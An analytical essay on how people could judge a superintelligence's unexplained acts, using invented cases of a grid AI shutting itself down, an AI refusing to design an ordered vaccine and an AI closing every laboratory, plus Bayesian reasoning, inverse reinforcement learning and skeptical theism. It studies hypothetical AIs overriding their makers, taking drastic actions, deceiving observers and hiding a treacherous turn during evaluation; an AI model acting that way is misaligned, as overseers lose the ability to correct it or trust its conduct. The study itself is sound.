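# Judging a superintelligence's actions when it withholds its reasons

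## The problem and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field of thought. If one existed, people might see it do something very consequential without learning why. They would have to judge the act from other evidence, such as its results or the AI's past conduct. How well they could judge it depends on what that evidence can show and on what "success" means, which is less obvious than it seems.

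This report uses three invented cases throughout. In the withdrawal case, an AI that manages a continent's power system shuts itself down, and the operators, who cannot restart it, go back to balancing the grid by hand. In the refusal case, a health ministry asks an AI to design a vaccine against a new virus, and the AI declines, although it could easily do so. In the drastic action case, an AI that controls a country's door locks and supply orders closes every biological laboratory in the country overnight. None of the AIs gives a reason.

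Each case has innocent and sinister explanations. The power-system AI may have stopped because it discovered that intruders were about to seize it and nothing else would keep them off the grid. It may also have stopped because of a fault, or because it wanted a blackout. The operators see the same dead console whichever explanation is true.

### Superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, gave the usual definition of a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them creative work in science, wisdom and dealing with other people. Social skills matter here because an AI that surpasses humans in them would also understand how its actions and silences look to people. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind set a higher standard in *From AGI to ASI*. They say a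 superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years.

No one has shown that a superintelligence exists. Elon Musk announced on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, but named no model and offered no specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. The computer scientist Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions. A week later the heads of OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, were still writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

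### Three standards of success

An AI's act can succeed in three senses: it can achieve the AI's own aim, do what the AI's makers intended, or be good for those it affects. Researchers call an AI aligned if it has the goals its makers intended and misaligned if it does not. An aligned AI's acts can still be bad for others.

Suppose the ministry in the vaccine case serves a government that plans to release the virus abroad once its own troops are immune. The AI works this out and refuses to design the vaccine because it wants to keep the virus from being used. The refusal achieves the AI's aim and spares many people, but it also defeats the intention of the AI's makers, who built it to design whatever vaccine the ministry ordered.

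Conversely, an act can do what both the AI and its makers wanted and still be bad for the country. Suppose the makers wanted no dangerous pathogen ever to escape from a laboratory, and had approved closing laboratories as a means. The AI shares that goal and closes the laboratories, and nothing escapes. But hospitals lose the laboratories that identify infections, and patients die of illnesses that doctors could have treated. The standards can also give different results because of luck. An AI that halts in order to cause a blackout has failed by its own standard if the operators can run the grid without it.

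People who ask whether an unexplained act "worked" often mix up these senses. Most of those affected care whether it was good for them. The makers can at least compare the act with what they intended. Judging whether the AI got what it wanted requires knowing what it wanted, and working that out from behaviour, which researchers call goal inference, is a hard problem in its own right.

The gap between the makers' intention and people's good may remain even if the makers intend nothing except people's good. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives a reason to think so in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, which imagines that ants have somehow gained the power to direct human beings and tells what follows in a series of short memoirs by the humans. He uses "alignment" to mean that the humans do what the ants would want "by the ants' own concepts", since that is how people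 usually think of aligning AI with humanity.

In the opening memoir, the humans devotedly build bridges for their ant colonies and spear anteaters. Then a disease starts killing the ants. Nothing in the direction the humans were given led them to study disease, so they keep doing their tasks well while the colonies collapse. In a later memoir, the humans are free to study the world but may take only actions that an ant could recognise. They identify a fungus and steer infected ants away from the nest, but they can't use an antifungal because it is too far beyond an ant's understanding, and many colonies collapse again. In both stories, the humans serve the ants exactly as the ants' concepts prescribe, and the ants die of a disease the humans could have learned to treat.

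Giving the humans more freedom creates other problems. In one memoir, the humans farm anteaters across the land because they get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, and the ants could not understand the scheme even afterwards. In another, the humans try to serve what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences debates rival theories and ends up sending some ants on voyages at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question is meaningful, because ants that could understand such options would be different creatures. If the Council gave up on the question and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for ants.

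If the humans had used the antifungal, the ants would have met a strange substance spreading through their nest, with no explanation they could understand, and it would have been the best thing anyone had ever done for them. But the ants would have no obvious way to tell the antifungal from the anteater farms, which would harm them. Closing the laboratories could likewise help humans or harm them.

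How much of the comparison with ants applies to people depends on the size of the gap between them and a superintelligence. Conitzer considers the possibility that the gap would be small enough for humans, with effort and help, to contribute usefully to its decisions. He sees no reason to be confident of this, and points to how little progress physicists have made in a century towards an intuitive grasp of quantum physics. Genewein and colleagues insist that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, but those limits do little to narrow the gap between it and its observers. The comparison is weakest because humans, unlike ants, can ask questions, keep records and build instruments. A collapsed ant colony is also a failure on any interpretation. Similarly, people who cannot follow an AI's methods may still recognise some of the outcomes it brings about, such as mass death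 or its absence.

### Withheld and inexpressible reasons

An AI may give no reasons for an action because it withholds them or because they are inexpressible. Withheld reasons are ones the AI could state, at least in part, but chooses not to. Inexpressible reasons are ones no human could follow even if the AI stated them. The AI is silent in both cases, but withholding is evidence about its goals because it is a choice, whereas inability mainly reflects the gap between what the AI and humans can understand.

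A single reason can be partly withheld and partly impossible to convey. In another of Conitzer's memoirs, the humans may inform the ants but not act for them. They become quite good at telling the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease. A superintelligence that closed the laboratories for biological reasons humans could not understand could presumably still name the building that worried it, or indicate that it feared an accident more than a theft. If it does not share even that much, it is withholding reasons, even if it could never have conveyed the rest.

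The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that some reasons must be inexpressible. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unexplainability as the impossibility of giving, for certain decisions, an explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. An AI's decision follows entirely from its input and its model, which in a neural network means billions of numerical weights. A full copy of the input and the model would account for the decision exactly, but it wouldn't help anyone understand it. A useful explanation has to be shorter and yet keep everything relevant to the decision. Yampolskiy's central argument treats this as the problem of lossless compression, which means shrinking a file so that a computer can restore the original bit for bit.

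No lossless method can shorten every file. There are 2^N strings of N bits, but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings. If a method shortened every N-bit string, at least two would share a shortened version, and there would be no way to determine which one to restore. Any given method can shorten fewer than one string in 500 by ten bits or more. Yampolskiy concludes from this that some decisions have no accurate summary. An AI could confine itself to decisions that it knows it can explain, but it would then pass over better ones.

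Yampolskiy's counting argument is sound, but it proves less than he needs. It shows that some strings cannot be compressed, without identifying any AI's decision as one of them. Incompressible strings have no pattern, so a decision that works in a world full of regularities is probably not one. His second argument starts from Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements have no proof. If decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the correspondence need not preserve what the decisions are about. Also, unlike an unprovable truth, any action an AI takes is the result of some finite computation.

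The demand for complete accuracy is the more serious weakness, at least for anyone who wants to judge an act rather than reconstruct it. An explanation that loses information is good enough to judge by when nothing it omits could overturn the verdict. Yampolskiy's own examples show this. In one, a mortgage system weighs a hundred facts about an applicant and explains its decision by the top one or two. The explanation is inaccurate because the other facts contributed and could have changed the result. Yet an applicant who learns that the repayments would exceed her income can check the claim and see that it would justify a refusal whatever the other facts contributed. If the network had actually used her address as a proxy for race, the short explanation would have left out the one thing that mattered. In the other example, a chess program explains its queen sacrifice by showing that the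 move forces checkmate in twelve. That explanation omits almost everything about how the program found the move, but it proves that the move was right.

A recent mathematical proof is the opposite case, an account that omits nothing but that nobody can read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to some 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, and is too long for any human to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it, as International Business Times reported in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the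 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independent checking programs still accepted it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

So people may still be able to check a conclusion even when nobody can follow the reasons for it. This is easier in mathematics than in the running cases, because experts had already agreed on exactly what the proof had to establish. Nobody has such an exact statement for "closing the laboratories was good for the country". A listener who gets a shortened explanation of that claim has to worry about what it omits, and Yampolskiy himself warns that an advanced AI could tailor highly believable lies to its audience.

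### The likelihood ratio

Some measure of how much a piece of evidence counts is needed for all this, and probability theory has a standard one. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the act was good, divided by its probability if the act was bad:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | good) / P(evidence | bad)

It enters a simple rule, a form of Bayes' theorem. The odds that the act was good, after the evidence, equal the odds before it times the ratio:

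posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

People might start with odds of 4 to 1 that a shutdown was good, then learn something that is three times as probable if it was bad as if it was good. This evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, so the odds drop to 4 to 3, a probability of about 57%.

The ratio has a value only once "good" is defined by one of the three standards. The AI's refusal to design the vaccine is strong evidence against the view that it did what its makers intended, because people who ask for a vaccine usually want one. The refusal is much weaker evidence about whether refusing was good for the world, which depends on who asked and why. Ratios from several pieces of evidence can be multiplied if each takes account of the earlier evidence, so a second reassuring report adds little if the same AI wrote both.

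The numbers that go into the rule are its weakest part. An insurer can estimate such probabilities from thousands of past claims, but there are no past superintelligences to count. Both the prior odds and the ratio therefore rest on judgement, and two careful people may differ widely on either. The rule is still useful because applying it requires each of them to consider how probable the evidence would be on the view they reject.

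Evidence with a likelihood ratio near 1 barely changes the odds. Years of good behaviour are almost no evidence that an AI is aligned if a misaligned AI would behave just as well until no one could stop it, a pattern known as the treacherous turn. Startling events can be just as uninformative. Suppose an AI managing a continent's power grid would halt itself without explanation once in a thousand years of operation, whether it was sound or malign. Such a halt would astonish the operators, but it would not help them determine which kind of AI they had.

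## What an action reveals about competence and goals

How much people can learn from an unexplained act depends mostly on whether they already know the agent's goal. If they do, they can often predict that a very capable agent will succeed, even though they can't predict any of the steps it will take. Otherwise, they have to infer the goal from the act, and a single act usually fits many goals.

### Predicting the outcome but not the moves

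The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the easier case with a game of chess against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. Yudkowsky is a weak player and can't predict Kasparov's moves. If he could predict every one, he could play at least as well as Kasparov. Yet he can predict with near certainty that Kasparov will win. Similarly, if a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know, he can't predict the friend's turns, but he is confident that they will arrive.

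Both predictions rest on a belief about what the other person wants and a belief that they can get it. Yudkowsky doesn't need to know where the drive starts, because his prediction would be the same if the friend lived on the other side of the city and took entirely different turns.

These beliefs also determine what an observer should conclude from a surprise. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, compares Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a 1997 chess match, with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. An observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random, using those probabilities. The observer therefore has the same expectations about both players' next moves. If Deep Blue plays a move to which the observer gave a 1% chance, it has probably found something the observer missed, so the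 observer should expect to do worse than before. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it is probably a random blunder.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) presents the difficulty of predicting moves as a general limit and offers a proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no one can predict its decisions precisely and consistently, even if they know its final goals.

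The proof rules out only perfectly accurate prediction. A beginner who predicts that Kasparov will not leave himself open to checkmate on the next move will almost always be right, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance. Some domains are also so simple that superior intelligence brings no advantage. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. He adds that this holds only while the player has to stay within the game, since a machine that could get a message out to the internet might pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

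People who judge an act after it has happened only need to recognise whether it was good, which is often much easier than predicting it. Most chess players can verify a checkmate that they would never have found. But Yudkowsky describes a situation in which observers can't recognise a good act either, because the agent relies on facts they don't know. People in the 11th century would have understood a plan to cool a house by running river water over its surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they did not know the physics that makes it work. They would still have noticed the room getting cooler if someone had switched one on.

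They could have judged the air conditioner because they knew what it was for and could feel the result. In the chess and airport examples, too, the observer knows the goal and can see the result. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, noted in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that chess has well-defined rules, moves and goals, and that the players have all the information. A spectator who did not know the rules could watch a checkmate without realising that anyone had won, and a passenger who did not know the destination could not tell whether the driver had reached it or taken a wrong turn.

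The drastic action case lacks both features. Nobody knows what the AI wanted when it closed the laboratories. If no epidemic follows, that alone won't show whether the AI prevented one or there was never any danger.

People who are confident in an AI's competence can infer that its action probably served its goal, even if they don't know what the goal was. The operators of the power system could infer this about the shutdown if they were sure that their AI was working properly. This would settle only one of the three standards of success, and the one that matters least to the people left without power. The inference also depends on the AI having worked properly, which a strange act should lead the operators to doubt.

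### How well people read superhuman moves

Board games offer some evidence on whether experts can tell brilliance from malfunction. In March 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the move as an exceptionally strong and novel idea, and as a prominent example of machine knowledge that humans lacked.

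When AlphaGo made the move, the experts watching had only their surprise to go on. They could be sure the move was good only after AlphaGo had won and they had studied the game at length. The move's fame may also lead people to overestimate how often strange moves are good, because they have much less reason to remember the odd moves of a program that lost.

Deep Blue is an example of the opposite error, though accounts of it differ. In the first game of the 1997 match, Kasparov was winning when Deep Blue moved a rook to the far end of the board on its 44th move. Kasparov advanced a pawn and the game ended, according to the score in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. In an interview that the statistician Nate Silver published fifteen years later, Campbell said that a bug had left the program unable to select a move, so it had picked one at random, according to Chess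 Daily News. Silver argued that Kasparov had taken the move for a sign of superior intelligence, and that this shook his confidence for the rest of the match.

Campbell was in a position to know about the bug, although *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, says only that it "allegedly" caused the move. The move's effect on Kasparov is less certain. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston thinks it clearly affected him, but that nobody will ever fully understand how it affected his play.

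Many retellings also confuse the rook move with one from the second game, which Kasparov found so unlikely for a computer that he accused IBM of cheating. Finley notes that accounts differ on when the mysterious move was played. His article applies the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's praise for an "incredibly refined" way of "defending while ahead" to the move that the bug produced. Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, applies the same words to the second game. Silver must be right, because Deep Blue was not ahead when it moved the rook in the first game. He also reports that the leading chess programs of 2015 all chose the move that had made Kasparov suspicious.

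Within two days, Kasparov, the best player in the world, faced two baffling moves by Deep Blue, one apparently random and the other sound. He then resigned the second game, though he could probably have drawn it because Deep Blue had put its king on the wrong square a move earlier. If he assumed that the machine had left him no escape, he overestimated it.

Such moves are hard to judge because a single one can leave observers undecided about a system they trusted almost completely. Suppose observers start with odds of 99 to 1 that a program is working properly. Suppose also that a working program plays a move that looks pointless to experts once in every 200 moves, and a broken one does so once in every two. The likelihood ratio for a pointless-looking move is then 0.005/0.5, or 1/100, which lowers the odds that the program is working to roughly even. In chess, the next twenty moves will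 usually settle the matter, but observers have no further moves to judge if an AI has shut itself down.

Experts can get better at reading a superhuman player if they have help. The study by Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Before each move AlphaZero explores possible continuations. The researchers recorded the activity of its neural network along the continuation it preferred and along inferior ones, and looked for patterns that distinguished them. In the simplest version, they searched for the sparsest list of numbers v that satisfied

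v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity in the preferred line and z⁻ its activity in an inferior line. Each list v that they found was a candidate "concept", a unit of knowledge that might lie behind a plan.

The researchers then kept a candidate concept only if they could find an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know it and could learn it from examples. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Next, they dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not represent those concepts consistently better than human games did.

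Four grandmasters who had held world championship titles then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each first tried a set of puzzles in which the right answer was AlphaZero's move. They next studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four improved. The largest gain was from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12, and the smallest was from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and in 24 of 51 after it. Of the 13 concepts, performance improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

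One of the puzzles shows the difficulty the grandmasters faced. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square from which it helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5, where a black pawn could immediately chase it back to e3. The detour looked pointless because its value depended entirely on a plan that nobody could see on the board. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences, and a few moves later this allowed White to sacrifice the queen for two lesser pieces and still come out better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

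Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) wrote in an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, that AlphaZero's knowledge was "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The later version presents the experiment only as a proof of concept. The experiment had four participants and no comparison group, so the gains could partly reflect easier puzzles in the final round, or grandmasters who had learned to expect counterintuitive answers. The grandmasters also saw only concepts that another program could learn, so we can infer little from their results about the thousands of patterns that the researchers discarded.

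Even so, people can probably follow a good part of what a superhuman player does. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many ordinary human chess concepts in the program's network, although it was trained without human games. But the grandmasters knew throughout that AlphaZero was trying to win, and they improved after its calculations had shown them where each move was leading. A superintelligence that withholds its reasons would not provide anything like those calculations.

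### Inferring an unknown goal

The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave goal inference a mathematical form in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, which is a number for each situation the agent might reach, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning takes the agent's behaviour and infers a reward that would make that behaviour the best choice.

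Ng and Russell recognised that many different rewards can always explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero in every situation fits any behaviour, because no alternative would earn the agent more. They suggested choosing a reward under which the agent's actual choices beat the alternatives by a wide margin, and preferring rewards that are small or zero in most situations. This method produces a definite answer, but the behaviour doesn't guarantee that this is the agent's real goal.

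Their method also assumes that the agent chooses perfectly. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They describe behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. A planner could be perfectly rational, biased, or always pick the worst option. Observers see only the behaviour that the reward and planner produce together. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

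The withdrawal case gives a small example. Suppose the AI has two options, to halt or to keep running, and it halts. At least three explanations fit:

| How the AI chooses | Reward for halting | Reward for running | What it does | Did halting serve its aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationally: it takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Halts | Yes |
| Perfectly anti-rationally: it takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Halts | No, running would have served it better |
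| By fixed habit: it always halts | None | None | Halts | It has no aim |

The same halt is a success by the AI's own standard in the first row, a failure in the second and neither in the third. Watching the AI for longer would not show which row describes it, because the anti-rational AI with the reversed reward does exactly what the rational AI does in every new situation, and a longer list of habits can reproduce whatever either of them did.

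When rival theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Reversing two signs, one in the reward and one in the planner, turns a program for the rational AI into one for the anti-rational AI, so the two are almost equally long. The explanation by habit needs only a program that generates the behaviour. The program for any other explanation must generate the same behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. Simplicity therefore can't eliminate the strange explanations, and may even favour them over the true one.

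An observer has to assume that a superintelligence is rational, because behaviour alone cannot show it. The anti-rational AI with the reversed reward would be just as successful at everything it did. Armstrong and Mindermann were mainly concerned with humans, whose irrationality is real and hard to separate from their preferences. A superintelligence should be much closer to rational, and it is natural to doubt that anyone would build a perfectly anti-rational one. Many people would go further and say that an agent which unfailingly brings something about must want it, whatever reward values it has inside. That is a principle about what counts as wanting, and no amount of behaviour could establish it.

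The assumption rules out the anti-rational AI, and it also rules out the habit if observers assume that the AI has a goal. Observers can then conclude only that the AI preferred halting to running, which is little more than a description of what happened. It might have wanted to keep intruders off the grid, or it might have wanted a blackout.

To separate those motives, people need to see what the AI does in different circumstances. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch, in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), worked out when this is enough. They assumed an agent that is nearly rational: it may take any option, but it takes better ones more often, according to a known formula. With two options and a standard level of randomness, the formula is

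P(halt) / P(run) = e^(V(halt) − V(run))

where V is the total value of an option, including the value of everything it leads to. If an AI halts about 2.7 times as often as it runs, halting must be worth one unit more than running, because e is about 2.7.

The formula does not show whether that unit comes from the value the AI places on halting itself or on the blackout that follows. If engineers install a backup system that keeps the lights on whatever the AI does, an AI that values halting in itself will still halt 2.7 times as often as it runs. An AI that wanted only the blackout will halt and run equally often, because it no longer gains anything from halting.

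Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. In a single environment, infinitely many rewards fit the behaviour, because observers can always move value between an act and its consequences. If they watch the agent pursue the same reward in two environments that differ enough, they can recover the reward except for an added constant, which doesn't affect any choice.

This is a strong result, but it requires a lot of information. The observers must know how often the agent takes each option in each situation, how random its choices are, and how each environment responds to them. The operators of the power system have seen their AI halt once, in one environment.

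In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and colleagues examined how much ambiguity remains when rewards are inferred from several kinds of data. Some of it is harmless. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. But two rewards that recommend the same behaviour in one environment may recommend very different behaviour when the effects of actions change. Someone who infers an AI's goal from years of routine purchasing may therefore settle on one that fits all those purchases but is useless for predicting what the AI will do once it controls a country's door locks.

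The central assumption, that the AI is rational, can also make its goals harder to infer, because a rational AI could behave strategically. People can still intervene in every environment they set up to study an AI. A misaligned AI that understands this has a reason to behave well in all of them and save its treacherous turn for later. The more rational observers assume the AI to be, the more seriously they have to take that possibility. They could vary the environment a thousand times without including one in which the AI's real goal would change its behavior.

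### Acts that serve almost any goal

Some acts reveal very little about an agent's goal because they are useful for nearly every goal. An AI that wants to cure cancer needs computing power, money and electricity, and so does an AI that wants to design the perfect chess program or take over a country. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, choosing actions by their expected consequences is enough, other things being equal, to make an AI behave this way, even if it has no special desire for resources.

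Suppose an AI quietly acquires many computers, and observers think there was a 90% chance it would do this if it were aligned and a 95% chance if it were misaligned. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. If the odds that the AI was aligned were 4 to 1 before, they are now about 3.8 to 1. These numbers are invented, but the two probabilities would be similarly close for any act that serves most goals.

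An unexplained action may still be strong evidence of competence. Arbital's article on Vingean uncertainty describes a hypothetical case in which people find a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. They could work out that the cables carry power efficiently, and infer that the builders were extremely intelligent, without any idea what the power was for. The article concludes that people may sometimes be surer of an agent's strategies than of its goals.

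Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, and that these reduce to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible. That seems too strong. An AI that wants only to finish one calculation and then stop has little use for a second data centre, and an AI whose makers would notice and object may do better without one. When many goals don't require gathering resources, or would be set back by it, an AI that gathers them anyway reveals more about itself.

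Closing the laboratories would leave open whether the AI was protecting people or weakening their defenses, even though it may look much more revealing than buying computers because few ordinary tasks require it. An AI that wanted to protect people from a dangerous pathogen would have reason to close the laboratories, and so would an AI that planned to release one, since people would use laboratories to identify the pathogen and develop a treatment. The closure would show that the AI cared about what happened in laboratories, or about what people could do with them.

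An action reveals most about an AI's goal when it would set back most other goals. Shutting itself down is an example, because an AI that has stopped running can usually do nothing more for its goal. The shutdown could be the result of a fault, but if the AI was working properly, it must have had a reason that outweighed everything it could have achieved by continuing. That rules out a great many goals, unless the AI arranged for another system to carry on its work.

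An AI's goal may become clear only from what it does with the resources it has gathered. Yampolskiy quotes a comment in which Bostrom predicts that a superintelligence would expand into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Bostrom made this prediction without first settling what the superintelligence would value, and matter and energy are useful for almost anything it might value. He expected its values to determine how it then rearranged the matter it had reached, since it would build structures containing as much as possible of whatever it valued. Anyone who waited for that evidence would learn what the AI wanted only after it had taken the resources.

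## Whether an act that looks bad may have reasons beyond human understanding

If a superintelligence closed every laboratory in a country, the act would look harmful to anyone who knew how much hospitals depend on laboratories. Someone could still defend the superintelligence by saying that it may have good reasons no human could grasp. Philosophers of religion have argued about a similar defence for decades, because many believers hold that God permits terrible suffering for reasons beyond human understanding.

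A "reason" for an act can be a motive, which is what moved the agent to act, or a justification, which is a consideration that would make the act right whether or not it moved the agent. If an AI closed the laboratories out of hostility and happened to prevent a deadly leak, its act would have a justification unrelated to its motive. In God's case the two would be the same, since a perfect being would know the justification and act on it.

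### The no-see inference

The philosopher William Rowe imagined a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* sets out the argument he built on such cases. If God exists, God permits an evil only if doing so is necessary for a greater good or to prevent something worse. But permitting some evils is not necessary for either, so God does not exist.

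Most of the dispute is about whether such pointless evils exist. Rowe thought the fawn's suffering was one, because the usual explanations don't fit. The fawn did not cause the fire by a free choice, and the pain did not improve its character. People who think hard about the case find no good that required the suffering, and Rowe concluded that there probably was none. His critic Stephen Wykstra called this step from "we see no good reason for this" to "there is no good reason for this" a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect that is usually too small to see.

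People often conclude that something is absent because they don't see it, and many of these "no-see" inferences are sound. Someone who opens a nearly empty fridge and sees no milk can safely conclude that there is none. But a doctor who drops a needle and sees no germs on it can't conclude that it is clean, because a contaminated needle would look the same. Wykstra (1984), in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*, proposed a condition that explains the difference. Seeing no reason for something supports the claim that there is none only if people would probably see a reason if there were one.

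Wykstra argued that Rowe's inference fails this condition. He compared humans to an infant who can't evaluate its parents' plans. The more intelligent and capable the parents are, the more they plan for a future the child can't yet imagine.

### Wykstra's condition in numbers

Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that a good reason exists, and let d be the probability that people would spot it if it did. Assume also that people never think they see a good reason when there is none, which is generous if an AI could mislead them. Bayes' theorem then gives

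P(good reason | none seen) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose an act is as likely as not to have a good reason. If people would spot such a reason 90% of the time, and they see none, the chance that one exists falls to 9%. If they would spot it only 10% of the time, the chance is still 47%.

The likelihood ratio is 1 − d, which is 0.1 in the first calculation and 0.9 in the second. It can never exceed 1, so failing to see a good reason never makes it more probable that one exists. At best, the defence that an AI's reasons are beyond human understanding leaves people about as confident as they were before the act.

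Wykstra originally stated his condition in terms of what people would see if things were different. Critics objected that this would rule out ordinary learning from experience. Suppose a child has napped at nursery every day for three months. Her parents can reasonably infer that she is napping today, even though the past three months would have been the same if she were awake now. *Foundations of skeptical theism*, by Wykstra and Perrine, defends the condition and reinterprets it as a claim about probabilities. A child who is awake today is more likely to be a poor sleeper, and a poor sleeper would probably not have napped every day for three months. On this reading, people can move from doubt to the belief that there is no good reason only if d is above one half.

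In the drastic action case, d depends on what kind of danger the AI might have found. Inspectors would probably find signs of a leak, such as sick workers or broken seals, but they would probably miss a danger that involved unknown biology. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI had a good reason, and that the reason is equally likely to be a leak or a danger from unknown biology. Suppose also that inspectors would find the leak 90% of the time and the unknown biology 10% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that the AI had a good reason drops to 33%. If it did have one, there is now a 90% chance that the reason involved unknown biology, so repeating the inspection would reveal much less.

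A long series of mysterious acts is also weaker evidence against the AI than it seems. Some defenders of Wykstra's approach point out that such evidence mainly rules out good reasons that people can usually see, and doesn't count against the possibility that the agent has good reasons people can never see. Suppose observers start with even odds that an AI has good reasons for everything it does, and think there is an even chance that any such reasons would always be invisible to them. However many mysterious acts they see, the probability that the AI has good reasons can't fall below one third.

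### Whether the goods we know are representative

Rowe also argued that since none of the goods people know about would justify God in permitting the fawn's suffering, probably no good would. The philosopher Michael Bergmann replied that people have no good reason to think the goods they know about are representative of all the goods there are.

Bergmann said the same about evils, and about the connections between goods and the evils that must be permitted to achieve them. He claimed only that we have no good reason to think our sample is representative, not that it is unrepresentative. In the formula, this means that people don't know d. If they start with even odds that there is a good reason for an act and don't see one, the probability that one exists could be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

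His point about connections is the most relevant to AI. AlphaZero's bishop move looked pointless even to a grandmaster who knew what the program was trying to achieve. In Conitzer's story about ants, the antifungal would have helped the colony survive, a good the ants already cared about, by means they couldn't understand. An AI that closed the laboratories could likewise be saving lives in a way nobody could follow, so its defenders wouldn't need to suppose it had discovered a new kind of good.

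### Moral paralysis

If apparently pointless suffering may serve an unseen good, it is unclear why anyone should prevent it. The legal scholar John Danaher illustrates this problem in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) with the example of someone who finds a child tied to a tree in the woods, bleeding heavily and about to die. Almost everyone would free the child and call an ambulance. But people who accept Bergmann's claims have to consider that a rescue might prevent some greater good. Sehon calls the result moral paralysis in *The problem of evil* (2010), and argues that a believer who takes this view "should have no confidence in her moral judgments".

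Stephen Maitzen, in *The Moral Skepticism Objection to Skeptical Theism*, defends a more limited version of the objection. He imagines an armed tribesman who walks into a jungle hospital and sees a stranger about to cut his wife open. The man has heard that oddly dressed magicians save dying people this way, and he believes he wouldn't recognise such a miracle if he saw one. He has no time to find out more. Maitzen thinks the man is allowed to attack the surgeon but has no duty to, because he has good reason to doubt his own judgement. If humans understand good and evil as poorly as the man understands surgery, they are allowed to rescue the child but have no duty to, a conclusion most people would also find unacceptable.

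Bergmann and the philosopher Michael Rea replied that theists typically believe God has commanded people to behave in certain ways and consider these commands reason enough to act. Theists can therefore have a reason to protect the child even if they know little about what is good overall.

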